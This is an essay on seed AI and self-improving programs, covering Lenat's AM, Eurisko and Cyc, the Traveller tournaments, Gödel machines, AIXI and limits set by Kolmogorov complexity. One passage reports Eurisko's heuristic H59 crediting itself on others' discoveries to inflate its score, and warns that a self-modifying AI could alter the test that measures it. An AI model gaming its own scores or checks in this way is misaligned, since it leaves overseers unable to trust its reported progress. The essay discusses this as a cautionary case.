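Yudkowsky graded a mind's model of something by what the mind can do with it, and called the four grades sensory, predictive, decisive and manipulative bindings. A model of a hamburger on a grill has a sensory binding if it corresponds to what is there, for example if it represents the meat as still pink. The binding is predictive if the mind can also tell that the meat will be black in twenty minutes. It is decisive if the mind can use such predictions to choose between actions, such as turning the hamburger over or leaving it. It is manipulative if the mind can start from the result it wants, a cooked hamburger at seven o'clock, and work backwards to the actions that will produce it.

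Working backwards from the goal becomes essential when there are many possible actions. Typing "hello world" takes eleven keystrokes, and 26 letters and a space bar allow more than five million billion sequences of that length. No one could type the phrase by predicting the result of every sequence and choosing the best, so people start with the words and work out which keys to press.

Some goals are too abstract to achieve in one step. Yudkowsky pointed out that he could choose to strike the H key but could not directly choose to write as well as Shakespeare. He had to break good writing down into things he could work on, such as spelling correctly and leaving out needless words. A seed AI with the goal of becoming more intelligent has the same difficulty, because no line of code sets its intelligence. It needs a manipulative fit with its own mind so that it can turn "think better" into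 a particular change.

A bare token named "hamburger" does not reach even the lowest grade. A program with only this token may recognize the correctly spelled word, but it can't match the word to anything it might see or smell. Without a model of the hamburger, it can't predict that the meat will burn, compare the results of turning it and leaving it, or plan when to start cooking.

Yudkowsky did not think connecting the token to other tokens would help. If someone randomly renamed all the tokens in such a network, he argued, nobody could tell whether G0025 had meant "hamburger" or "chair". He cited the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who likened the problem to learning Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese.

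This argument is stronger for small networks than for large ones. Yudkowsky himself thought a Martian could read a large table of sums and discover that it was about arithmetic, because the entries form a recognizable pattern. A large enough network of everyday facts might also have a pattern that fits only one set of meanings. He said the gap could not be crossed with such a network, but offered no test. Even if the Martian succeeded, the program that stored the network would be no better at recognizing a hamburger.

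### Common sense, or a mind that can acquire it

Yudkowsky refused to rely on an unintelligent core, although he conceded that evolution had produced general intelligence without any general cognition of its own. He argued that evolution cannot plan, so every part of the human mind had to be useful before the whole existed, and very complex abilities accumulated before evolution happened upon general intelligence. Human designers can plan several parts together, so he thought their AI could be general while it was still primitive.

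He compared a mind to a body to explain why the seed needs many parts from the beginning. The heart isn't specialized for hunting, but an animal without one can't hunt or do anything else. He blamed AI's past failures on the search for a single principle of intelligence that would make the other parts unnecessary. The comparison doesn't show which parts a mind needs, and he accepted that five levels would be useless unless they were the right ones.

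None of this requires the seed to have everyday knowledge, such as what a hamburger is. Yudkowsky wanted programmers to write the modalities and leave the AI to learn most of its knowledge, because a concept written by a programmer may be opaque or isolated. If it is opaque, the AI can use it but can't take it apart and change it. If it is isolated, the AI lacks the related concepts it would have picked up while learning it.

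His main example is the number five. Programmers could easily write a detector that counts billiard balls, but it would not count groups of balls or the AI's own thoughts unless they had planned for those too. He preferred to let the AI learn first that objects don't disappear, then that one peg can't fill two holes, and finally that it can match two groups one to one with nothing left over. It could then recognize five things by matching them with a remembered group of five. Having built this procedure itself, the AI could also alter it. If it required at least one thing to be left over in the new group, it would have the concept of more than five.

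To teach an AI the concept of five, Yudkowsky proposed a series of gates at which it has to choose the option with five balls. It passes if it gets ten gates in a row right on the first try. With two options at each gate, random guessing would succeed once in 1,024 attempts. But if the AI takes a fixed time to process each ball, it could pass without learning the concept, by choosing whichever option takes about 20 milliseconds to process. Researchers had made a similar mistake with infants, who seemed to respond to the number of objects in a picture but were responding to the length of the outlines.

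The AI also has to know what a button is before it can play. Yudkowsky acknowledged this chicken-and-egg problem and proposed to "cheat" by writing a few concepts by hand, which the AI would later replace with its own. He also wanted it to expect objects to continue to exist, as human infants do. These concepts and expectations would give the seed a little common sense to start with. It would also need to be able to learn everyday facts, but would not need a large store of them.

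Other designers of general AI also emphasized learning. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) define their subject as systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones. The definition does not specify any everyday knowledge. Their chapter on their own system, Novamente, covers self-modification together with learning through experience. In the same book, Peter Voss proposes a "direct path" to general intelligence and describes its foundational cognitive capabilities before he discusses how to increase it.

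Yudkowsky's design depends heavily on whether lessons from a simulated world carry over to harder problems. He admitted that putting virtual pegs in virtual holes would be impressive only if the AI went on to solve harder problems with what it had learned, and he had no results to show that it would. He also required the simulated worlds to share important features with real life, including uncertainty, unpredictable events and the need to act in real time. Static program listings have none of these features, so a seed that knew only its own source code would probably not get the experience his design calls for. Watching programs run and interact with people or with one another would come closer.

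## Eurisko, Cyc and the case for common sense first

Yudkowsky had no working seed to test his design on, but Douglas Lenat had Eurisko, a program that rewrote some of its own rules. Lenat's experience with it convinced him that a program must know a great deal about the everyday world before it can learn much by itself. In 1984 he began work on Cyc, a store of common sense that people would write by hand, and he kept at it until he died in 2023. Yudkowsky, who admired Eurisko, thought Lenat had wasted his life on Cyc.

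### AM and its agenda

Eurisko grew out of AM, the program in Lenat's doctoral thesis at Stanford. In *AM*, Lenat (1976) treated mathematical discovery as a search guided by heuristics. He gave the program 115 concepts from set theory and 243 heuristics, but no data and no particular problem to solve.

AM stored each concept as a frame, a record with named slots. A frame had slots for the concept's definition, examples, generalizations and worth, a number for how useful the concept was. Many slots started out empty, and the program worked to fill them. AM kept an agenda of tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, and each task had reasons that determined its priority. The program took the task with the highest priority and ran the heuristics that applied to it. These could fill a slot, create a new concept or add more tasks to the agenda.

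Under one of Lenat's heuristics, the program should look for a more general version of any condition that is rarely true. For example, two sets seldom have exactly the same members. Relaxing this condition to "the same length" makes it true more often and leads towards the idea of number. The program could also relax it to "the same first element", which Lenat listed as a bad example because it leads nowhere useful.

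AM's definitions were short programs in Lisp, a language in which programs have the same form as the data they work on. The definition of a set of sets, for example, checked that something was a set and that all its members were sets. AM substituted "list" for "set" and got a working test for a list of lists. It then treated the new test as the definition of a concept and might later search for examples. In this way it reached the natural numbers, the prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Lenat regularly stopped the program to examine its results, and gave familiar concepts their usual names.

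AM had to decide what was worth pursuing, though it did not have to prove anything. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, points out that a program can easily generate endless true theorems from a set of axioms, but that telling which of them mathematicians would find interesting is much harder. He is unsure how much this depends on abstract principles and how much on the social history of mathematics. If history matters a lot, a program that knows only set theory cannot work out which theorems are interesting.

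### Heuristics that change heuristics

AM could invent concepts but not heuristics. Lenat conceived Eurisko in 1976 to remove this limit, and at first he let AM's heuristics work on one another. Lenat reports in *EURISKO* (1983) that the results were terrible time after time. Each heuristic had an IF part and a THEN part, and some of these parts were more than a page of Lisp. A small change usually breaks a page of code, though it often turns a two-line definition into another sensible one.

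Over the next six years he split these parts into many short slots. One slot held a quick test of whether a heuristic might apply, another a more thorough test, and others what to print, what to conjecture or which concepts to define. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and changes began to produce useful heuristics. Because each heuristic was now a frame like any other concept, with its own worth and record of successes and failures, one heuristic could examine, rate and alter another.

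Lenat followed one of them, H12, through a complete cycle. H12 had worked many times, and another heuristic was to try generalizing anything that had often succeeded, so Eurisko added generalizing H12 to its agenda. When it reached that task, it applied a further heuristic that changed the AND joining the conditions in H12's quick test to OR. The new version, H12′, passed its quick test much more often, since it needed to meet only one of the conditions. But it passed the thorough test no more often than before, and it saved no noticeable time.

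Eurisko's records showed that the change had been a mistake, so the program deleted H12′. It then wrote several heuristics that would have prevented it, including rules against replacing AND with OR in an IF slot, generalizing a quick test, and changing the main connective in any slot. Most of these rules were too sweeping, so Eurisko followed each one only some of the time and recorded the results. The rule about AND and OR became permanent, as did a variant of the rule about quick tests.

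This is recursive self-improvement on a small scale, because the program became slightly better at changing its own heuristics. Lenat had also stored Eurisko's main control loop as frames so that the program could improve it, but every attempt produced bugs. He blamed this on the program's "inadequate mastery of programming, of models of learning, and so on".

Eurisko did a little better with smaller pieces of its code. Lisp has a fast test, EQ, for whether two names refer to the same object in memory, and a slower one, EQUAL, for whether two objects have the same contents. Eurisko found that EQUAL is true whenever EQ is, and began to substitute one for the other in its own code. Replacing EQUAL with EQ usually introduced a bug, and the opposite change was usually useless, but a substitution occasionally helped. Lenat concluded, as Yudkowsky later did, that a random change to a large program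 is likely to cause an error.

Heuristic H59, one of the first that Eurisko wrote, exposed a different problem. Its worth soon reached 999 out of a possible 1,000, and Lenat could not see why at first. When he watched it closely, he found that whenever a highly rated conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Eurisko credited the heuristics on that list, so H59 scored well without discovering anything.

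Lenat found this type of fault very hard to prevent, because the heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually put a small amount of code where the rest of the program could not modify it. A seed AI that can rewrite all of its code has no such protected place. If it can change the test that measures its improvement, a rising score no longer shows that it has improved.

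### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's best-known success was in Trillion Credit Squadron, a contest for players of the science-fiction game Traveller. Each player had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet and more than a hundred pages of rules to follow. A ship had about 50 features with around ten possible values each, which allowed roughly 10⁵⁰ designs, and a fleet could include up to 100 different ones.

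Lenat typed in 146 frames that described the game. Eurisko designed fleets, simulated battles between them and compared the winner with the loser. It then proposed rules that would have favoured the winning design, and tested them on earlier battles or on new fleets. It began with twenty large, fairly fast ships, each with one huge gun. The game's designers had used a mathematical model to calculate that roughly this kind of fleet was the best possible. Eurisko's changes were random at first, but the rules it learned soon guided them towards more numerous, smaller ships with heavier armour.

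Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small missiles. In a typical battle, an enemy with twenty large ships sank about fifteen of Eurisko's in the first exchange and lost five. After the second exchange the enemy had 11 ships and Eurisko had 70, and after two more the enemy had one. Eurisko's fleet won the national tournament in July 1981, making Lenat the top-ranked player in the United States. He later told the journalist George Johnson that he had never played Traveller by hand.

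Some of the fleet's strangest features came from accidents. In one simulation, a tiny lifeboat was the only survivor on its side, and the enemy could not hit it round after round. Eurisko turned this into a rule to include one such ship in every fleet. If the fleet was losing, the small ship could hold the front line alone while the others withdrew for repairs. The battle would then in effect start again. Lenat explained this to his opponent in the final, who did some calculations and surrendered.

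The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and among other things banned the repair of damaged ships. Many of Eurisko's designs were now illegal or useless, but most of its general heuristics about the game still worked. One was to choose a solution that was nearly, but not quite, extreme. Eurisko used this heuristic to quickly design a ship with almost no defences, which played a key part in the new fleet. Most of the other ships were very fast and had no armour, the reverse of the year before, and Eurisko won again.

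Lenat gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the 1981 win and Eurisko about 40 per cent. The program used 1,300 hours of computing time, and after every 12 hours or so he looked through the results, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. Eurisko produced all the unusual designs and identified most of them as valuable. Lenat identified the rest and caught mistakes that would have wasted a great deal of the program's time. He thought neither could have won alone.

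Lenat believed that Eurisko did well in the tournaments partly because it had no common sense, which is some evidence against the view that common sense must come first. Human players designed fleets that would make sense in a real navy, while Eurisko had few preconceptions and looked for gaps in the rules. For example, a hit on the crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 crew members and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat admitted that little of this would apply to real ships. Eurisko's frames also already contained the rules of the game it had to win, and it could find out by simulation within half an hour which of two fleets was better. A program that has to improve its own thinking in general has no such rules and no such test.

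### What outsiders could check

For a long time, nearly everything known about AM and Eurisko came from Lenat. In their paper *AM*, Graeme Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used his thesis as an example of AI research that builds impressive programs without clearly stating the ideas behind them. They found AM's techniques obscure despite the program's performance. They doubted that its agenda was as simple as the thesis suggested, where it did little more than choose the most promising task and the heuristics did the rest. Many of the published heuristics, such as one that rated a conjecture as interesting if it was "frequently used", were also too vague for anyone else to program.

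Lenat conceded much of this, agreeing that the description had been sloppy in places and that AI researchers should report their work better. He still maintained that the control structure was as simple as he had said and that the complications were in the heuristics. Some of the 243 rules in the thesis were parts of larger pieces of code, so by another count AM had only about 150. This leaves it unclear which parts of the program produced its discoveries. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a success for its novel behaviour but a methodological failure, since no follow-up studies had established why it succeeded and where it failed.

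Such studies became easier after Lenat's death. In November 2023 a programmer began searching an archive of Stanford's old computer files for file names that appear in the thesis. White_Flame describes in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* how this search turned up the code of both programs, along with files for Traveller. A password had protected them while Lenat was alive. Another programmer has since run Eurisko with almost no changes, and seveno4 gives instructions in *EURISKO* for loading it into a revived version of the Lisp system it was written for.

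The reports that the code exists and runs are therefore correct, but they don't confirm the tournament story. Lenat did much of his later work on a machine at Xerox, and a programmer who joined him on Cyc remembered him using a saved copy of the machine's memory that he had been adding to for three years. That copy is probably lost. To check how Lenat divided the credit between himself and the program, someone would have to run it from the first Traveller fleet, without removing its bad heuristics, and see how far it gets.

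### Why the discoveries ran out

AM made many of its discoveries early and then slowed down. It went back to elementary arithmetic and eventually printed a warning that no task on its agenda had a priority above 200. Lenat could get it making discoveries again by adding heuristics, but only temporarily.

Lenat and the computer scientist John Seely Brown tried to explain this in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984). Yuxi Liu's *Cyc* (2025), a history of Lenat's work, summarizes part of their explanation. Each of AM's interesting discoveries depended on about two dozen heuristics, and each heuristic contributed to about two dozen discoveries, so AM made about as many discoveries as it had heuristics. A program with around 250 heuristics that could not produce new ones would find around 250 interesting things and then have little left to do.

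The rest of the explanation is that many ideas in elementary mathematics take only a line or two to write in Lisp, so small changes to one useful definition often gave another. As AM built new concepts out of earlier ones, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the same kinds of change produced useful concepts much less often. While writing the paper, Lenat and Brown also realized that they had unknowingly given AM a good deal of mathematical knowledge beyond its 115 starting concepts. Its basic operations included tests for whether two things were similar or whether something happened "not often", and the code for these tests suited elementary mathematics.

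Eurisko could write new heuristics and new kinds of slots, so neither limit should have applied to it as strictly. In mathematics it started with about 200 concepts, considered another thousand in 500 hours and found 200 of them interesting. Eleven of those were valuable new heuristics and seven were new types of slot. One heuristic was that a program should look for a fast way to run an operation in reverse before doing so even once. Eurisko learned this from multiplying numbers, which is quick, and finding all the ways to factor a number, which is slow. But it found no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. Eventually it ran out of things to try in Traveller too, and merged the rest of that agenda into its agenda for games in general.

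Eurisko did better at designing three-dimensional computer chips. A heuristic about symmetry led it to a simple device that carried out two logical operations at once. About one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting, and the search took about ten times as much computing as the one for Traveller fleets. Lenat concluded that Eurisko worked best in areas people had explored little and where it could run experiments inside the computer. He also saw that a program experimenting on a simulation of Newton's physics may rediscover Newton's laws but will not find Einstein's, since nothing in the simulation depends on them.

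Ken Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, wrote that AM had seemed to bring superintelligent machines within reach, but that no generation of automated mathematicians had followed. He thought it unusual that Lenat had gone back to explain what went wrong, since AI researchers tended to drop a project after showing a few examples. But Lenat's explanation changed. After AM, he blamed the lack of new heuristics, and after the first attempts at Eurisko, he blamed the way the program stored them. When he began Cyc, he blamed a shortage of knowledge. These explanations are compatible, but Lenat never tested them against each other by changing one part of the program and keeping the rest the same.

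### From Eurisko to the knowledge pump

Lenat's new explanation was that learning happens at the edge of what the learner already knows. A cook who has made many sauces can learn another from a single sentence, while someone who has never cooked needs to be told what "reduce" means and how to know when to stop. By this explanation, AM and Eurisko stopped making progress because they had already found what was close to the few hundred things Lenat had told them.

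In an interview for WIRED's *CYC-O* (1994), he said that around 1983 he had noticed almost every branch of AI "hitting the same brick wall", which was the lack of common sense. For instance, a medical program that knows only symptoms and drugs may accept that a patient is 200 years old and recommend a dose.

In their 1987 paper *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum turned this into three hypotheses. According to the Knowledge Principle, a program that performs a complex task well must know a great deal about the world in which it operates. The Breadth Hypothesis adds that, to deal with the unexpected, a program must be able to fall back on more general knowledge and to draw analogies with specific knowledge from distant subjects. If the medical program has no rule about an age of 200, it can fall back on the fact that people rarely live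 past 100. It could also compare the entry with a misprint in a bank statement and suspect an extra zero. The third hypothesis is that AI is an empirical science, so researchers have to test their ideas on large problems.

The Knowledge Principle does not by itself imply that a seed needs common sense. Eurisko satisfied it in the game Traveller by having a great deal of knowledge about that game. The Breadth Hypothesis does imply a need for everyday knowledge, but only in a program that will meet situations its makers did not foresee. A program that redesigns its own mind would meet many such situations.

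Cyc was supposed to provide the missing breadth. People would enter everyday facts and rules by hand until the program had enough of them to learn for itself, first by reading and later by carrying out experiments. Lenat compared the early work to priming a pump. At the end of the 1980s Cyc had about half a million entries, and its developers expected some 5 million by the middle of 1990 and 50 million by the end of 1994. At roughly that point, they expected it to become cheaper for Cyc to learn mostly on its own and from online texts than for people to keep adding entries.

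The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith objected to the plan in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia*, his 1991 review of the *Thresholds* argument. He complained that Lenat and Feigenbaum went from a few very broad hypotheses straight to the details of entering knowledge, and left out the theory that should connect them. He also thought they had kept too much of traditional logic, which treats a statement as having a fixed meaning wherever it appears. In Smith's view, a statement's meaning depends on how someone who takes part in the world uses it. "The shop is closed" can be a fact about this evening, a warning not to set out, or news that a business has failed. An encyclopedia can list all three meanings, but nothing it does depends on which one is right.

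Lenat thought it was mystical to claim that a program needs a body or a life in the world, and that people who hoped to avoid the work of entering knowledge wanted something for nothing. He defended Cyc mainly on practical grounds, arguing that the team did not need a general solution to the old problems of representing time, belief or cause, only a treatment good enough for the facts it had to enter. In 1993 he and R. V. Guha wrote that Cyc was an engineering effort and not an experiment "whose sole purpose is to test a hypothesis". This is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim that AI is an empirical science, because researchers can always continue an engineering project a little longer but must decide before an experiment what would count as failure.

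### What Cyc became

The crossover did not come in 1994. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) reported that a person-century of work had produced about 100,000 general concepts and a million handwritten axioms, from which Cyc had inferred and stored millions more. He still described applications that Cyc "soon will" make possible, and the team still spent most of its time writing down knowledge.

In 2016 the project's supporters announced that Cyc was ready for commercial use. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how it flagged a possible case of insider dealing. Cyc combined an organizational chart, which showed that two people had sat next to each other several years earlier, with the rule that people who sit next to each other know each other. That rule is the kind of unstated premise that McCarthy wanted the advice taker to use. But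 when a customer had a new problem, the company's staff still interviewed experts, read the customer's documents and entered what they learned into Cyc, which was supposed to have taken over this work more than twenty years before.

Liu puts the totals after 40 years at about 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Comparing these with Lenat's figures for 1995 gives a rough test of whether the crossover ever happened. Lenat's million axioms in a hundred person-years come to 10,000 per person-year, or about forty per working day. Liu's totals come to 15,000 per person-year. The comparison is inexact, because the two counts may not include the same things and some of the later work went into applications. Even so, if Cyc had begun to learn mostly by reading, the number added per person-year should have risen many times over, but it rose by only about half.

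Cycorp, the company that took over the Cyc project in 1995, survived for decades and had paying customers. But according to Liu, all of Cyc's known commercial uses relied on standard methods that larger companies also offered, and nothing suggests that common sense gave it an advantage over them. Cyc never took part in public benchmarks, few researchers outside the company used it, and OpenCyc, a free version of part of the system, eventually closed.

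*One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016) reports that the machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos called Cyc "the most notorious failure in the history of AI". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who wrote a paper with Lenat shortly before Lenat's death, was kinder. He said that Lenat never completely succeeded but "showed us at least part of the way", according to the notice *Douglas B. Lenat*.

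### Content or architecture?

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about Lenat in 2008, when Cyc was 24 years old. Yudkowsky wrote that Eurisko had lacked insight, meaning the abstract knowledge that lets people cross a huge space of possibilities without searching most of it. He saw Cyc as a wrong turn. Hanson replied that Lenat had his own theory of why Eurisko stopped, and that someone who admired the program as much as Yudkowsky did should take Lenat's lesson from it seriously. Hanson summed up this lesson as "architecture is overrated". In his view, AI programs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little, and researchers made this worse by starting each project from nothing instead of adding to a shared store of knowledge.

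Yudkowsky replied with a list of his earlier essays, which made much the same points as his calculator and hamburger token examples. Hanson doubted that Lenat would disagree with any of these points. Hanson thought the question was how much a program has to know, and the essays did not answer it.

The disagreement matters for seed AI because the two views imply different kinds of growth. If architecture is the main obstacle, a program that finds a better design for itself could make a sudden, large improvement. If content is the obstacle, the program still has to acquire millions of facts after each redesign, and its growth is limited by how fast it can find and check them. Hanson likewise argued that sudden growth from a better architecture is less plausible if architecture matters less than people think. He also saw little in Cyc to suggest that human-level AI was close, because it held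 only a small fraction of what people know.

Eurisko provides evidence for both sides. It improved markedly when Lenat divided its heuristics into smaller slots, which changed how the program stored its knowledge but added no new facts about the world. Guha and Lenat later dismissed this sort of work as twiddling with architecture, and wrote that sooner or later someone would have to "bite the Content bullet". On the other hand, Eurisko made no progress in Traveller until Lenat had typed in 146 frames about the game, and AM needed more built-in mathematics than Lenat had realized.

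Hanson also wrote that if knowledge is as important as Lenat thought, serious AI projects ought to import Cyc's. He predicted that programs that could use Cyc would be feasible well before programs that could use ordinary human writing, because Cyc was much better organized. Another participant in the discussion did not take that for granted.

The doubt was justified. The systems that did acquire broad everyday knowledge got it by training on enormous amounts of ordinary text, and Cyc's carefully organized facts played no significant part. This supports Yudkowsky, since making that text usable took a different kind of architecture, but it also supports Hanson and Lenat, since the systems that worked took in a vast amount of content.

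Cyc's failure is therefore evidence against writing common sense by hand, at forty facts a day, in the hope that a program will eventually take over. It is much weaker evidence on whether a program needs common sense. Cyc never reached the 50 million entries at which its makers had expected the change, so a defender can say that it never had enough knowledge to start, although each missed date made this harder to believe. Lenat also never ran Eurisko with Cyc, which would have been the most direct test of his explanation for Eurisko's decline. White_Flame writes that Lenat originally intended Cyc as a source of knowledge for Eurisko's discovery engine. If Eurisko had then kept finding new heuristics past the point where it used to stop, Lenat would have had good evidence that it had stopped because it knew too little.

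## What a program can gain by improving itself with no outside input

Lenat concluded that a self-improving program stops improving once it has used up the knowledge people gave it. A more hopeful view is that a program can start with almost nothing and get the rest from the improvement loop. In 2007 a blogger writing about seed AI proposed a simple experiment that starts with a program that produces random output. The experimenter treats this output as new programs, gives each one an intelligence test, and feeds the scores back to the program that generated the new ones. Any new program that beats the best score so far takes over generating programs.

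The test provides all the direction in this loop. Suppose only one string of 100 bits passes. There are about 10³⁰ strings of that length, so a random writer that makes a billion attempts per second would need tens of trillions of years. If the test instead gives a point for each correct bit, the writer can flip one bit at a time, keep the changes that raise the score, and finish after at most 100 flips. The writer is no more capable than before, but whoever designed the test had to know the correct string.

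The blogger warned that a test that was too simple would produce an AI that was good at that test and nothing else. The test must also reward skill at writing programs, or the loop won't be recursive.

A reader objected that programs invented in this way would predict nothing better than chance, because they would not come from experience of a real world. The objection holds for facts that could have been otherwise. A program with no outside input can't work out how a coin landed yesterday or when the shops close in a town. But it can work out that 97 is prime, because this follows from the rules of arithmetic. If the test is about the weather, someone has to give the program weather records, which the loop can then learn from.

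In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) asked for something stricter, a simulation of recursive self-improvement in which the agents had to work out for themselves how to improve. He ruled out both outside advice and an outside test that selects among random changes, so the blogger's loop would not qualify.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) replaced the test with mathematical proof. A Gödel machine is a theoretical design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It starts with a problem solver, which deals with the outside world and may not be very good, and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. The proof searcher starts from six groups of axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof.

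| Axioms | What they describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each instruction changes the machine's memory | The instruction counter goes up by one unless the program jumps |
| Initial state | The software the machine starts with | The value of particular bits in the original code |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, probability and operations on strings | The rules for calculating an expected value |
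| Environment | How inputs may depend on the machine's actions | A set of probability distributions that could govern the inputs |
| Reward | The costs of actions and the value of inputs | A penalty when a robot bumps into an obstacle |
| Utility | The overall goal | The expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life |

Writing the axioms for hardware, initial state and mathematics requires no knowledge of everyday life. The environment axioms supply knowledge of the world, and the reward and utility axioms define the goal. The environment axioms can range from very weak, specifying only that some computable process produces the inputs, to a description of a world that the machine can predict completely.

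To find proofs, a Gödel machine tries out short programs called proof techniques, each of which writes a proof and proposes a new version of the software. The search runs in phases and gives more time to techniques with a higher initial probability. A technique with a probability of 1/8 gets one step in phase 3, two in phase 4 and 128 in phase 10. Techniques can extend a proof only with axioms, valid inferences and records of what is in the machine's memory, so they cannot insert a false step. The memory also holds any inputs from outside, so the machine can learn from observation, but the design does not require such inputs.

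The machine rewrites itself when it has proved that

*utility of switching to the new program now > utility of continuing with the old one.*

Continuing with the old program includes searching for other rewrites. Suppose the machine expects a total reward of 100 if it never changes and 110 if it adopts the rewrite it has just found. If it expects 115 from continuing to search, because it will probably find a better rewrite soon, the inequality is false and the machine does not switch. If finding a better rewrite would take so long that continuing is worth only 105, it can switch as soon as it has the proof. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem is based on this comparison. If the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine carries out is better than waiting for its proof searcher to find another. The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite, or that its axioms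 describe the world correctly.

Some improvements need very little knowledge of the world. Schmidhuber gives the example of a change that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. It may be easy to prove that this change is worth the short time it takes, whatever the exact rewards are. In another of his examples, it is 8:00 in the evening, the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8:30, so the machine should change its plans and go shopping at once. To prove this, it needs to know when the shops close, that a closed shop sells no food, and that hunger will reduce its reward. McCarthy's advice taker needed similar premises to get to the airport, and a Gödel machine has to get such premises from its axioms or from observation.

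Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine will miss some useful rewrites. Search time is a more serious problem in practice. Schmidhuber shows that the search is at most a constant factor slower than the best proof technique, but that factor is one divided by the technique's probability. For a technique of 100 binary instructions, the factor is about 10³⁰. The machine may later find a way to reduce it, but it has to find its first proof with the slow search.

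### AIXI

AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, starts with no specific knowledge of its environment. It considers every environment that a computer could simulate and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. After each observation, it shifts weight towards the environments that best predicted that observation. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward over a set period.

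In a simple case with only two possible environments, AIXI faces two buttons, one of which gives a reward. It begins with equal weight on each possibility, and it can't work out which button gives the reward until it presses one. If it presses the left button and gets nothing, all the weight moves to the right one. AIXI can therefore start without common sense, but it needs observations to learn.

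It also needs unlimited computation for each action. Schmidhuber describes a limited version that runs every suitable program of up to *l* bits for up to *t* steps before it acts. With programs of up to 100 bits and a limit of 1,000 steps, this could take about 10³³ steps per action, after an even longer search for proofs about which programs are suitable. Neither version ever rewrites its own procedure.

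Yampolskiy hypothesizes that self-improving programs might all end up as something like a computable AIXI, whatever seed they started from. He expects this only if intelligence has an upper limit, and he lists exceptions, such as programs that specialize in different environments.

### The information bound

There is a precise limit on how much information a closed loop can add. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x*, written K(*x*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints *x* and stops. *Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (1990), a handbook chapter, gives the example of a string of *n* ones, which a program of about log *n* bits can print. A string of a million ones is a million bits long, but a program to print it needs only the number 1,000,000, which takes 20 bits, and a little code that is the same for any number.

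Suppose a deterministic program *p* runs for *t* steps with no input and leaves *x* in its memory. To describe *x*, write down the shortest description of *p* and the shortest description of *t*. Put a fixed instruction in front of them to reconstruct *p*, run it for *t* steps and print the memory. This is a complete description of *x*, and the shortest one can't be longer, so

K(*x*) ≤ K(*p*) + K(*t*) + *c*.

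The constant *c*, the length of the fixed instruction, depends on the programming language but not on *p*, *t* or *x*. Writing the number *t* takes about log₂ *t* bits, so a million steps add about 20 bits and a trillion steps about 40, plus a few bits to mark where the number ends. After a million steps, a seed of one megabyte, or 8 million bits, can be described in about 8,000,020 bits plus the constant. The number of times the program has rewritten itself doesn't matter, because every rewrite follows from the original code.

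Yampolskiy reports a similar result by Mahoney, which is that when each program writes an improved successor, complexity grows at most with the logarithm of the number of generations. Suppose the goal is to reach large numbers. The first program counts by ones and writes a second that counts by twos, which writes a third that counts by threes, and so on. Each program is better than the last by Mahoney's definition, but the millionth differs from the first only in its step size, which takes about 20 bits to specify.

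The bound also limits how much everyday knowledge a sealed program can contain. Suppose the shortest description of an encyclopedia is a billion bits long. After a million steps, the one-megabyte seed's memory can't consist of the encyclopedia alone. The seed could print every possible text in order of length and eventually reach the encyclopedia. But someone would need about 992 million bits to tell it where to stop, so most of the information would come from that person. Yudkowsky similarly argues in *Complexity and Intelligence* that a few hundred bits might be enough to describe the laws of the whole universe, but picking out the Earth would take far more.

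Yudkowsky argues that a closed program could become more intelligent without becoming more complex, because complexity doesn't determine ability. For example, adding random bits to a program makes it more complex but no better at mathematics. He imagines a program that simulates evolution with 10⁴⁴ organisms and prints out the winner. The winner is no more complex than that program, but it may be able to do much more than the organisms at the start.

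The bound rules out some abilities. A contributor to the online discussion *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* points out that only a complex program can eventually predict every sequence up to a high level of complexity. For any program that predicts the next bit, some sequence always has the opposite bit. Running the predictor and reversing its answers generates this sequence, so it is hardly more complex than the predictor. A closed program can't exceed this limit, but real programs probably fail long before they reach it. Yudkowsky discusses a similar limit for programs that decide whether other programs will ever stop. He would be astonished if a machine with 500 internal states could do this for every machine with up to 50.

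### What computation adds

The rules of chess already determine whether White can force a win, but nobody knows the answer. A program can likewise contain all the information that determines an answer and still be unable to find it in a reasonable time. Computation can turn some of this implicit knowledge into skill.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing program that started with the rules of chess and a learning algorithm, but no human games. It played against itself and trained a neural network to predict which moves its search would select and who would win. A better network made the search stronger, so the next games were better to learn from, although the human-written learning algorithm did not change. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength, and its network came to contain megabytes of information about openings,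 tactics and the value of pieces.

Almost none of this is new as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, because the rules, the learning program, its random starting numbers and a step count are enough to reproduce the trained network. But reproducing it from that short description takes thousands of hours on specialized chips.

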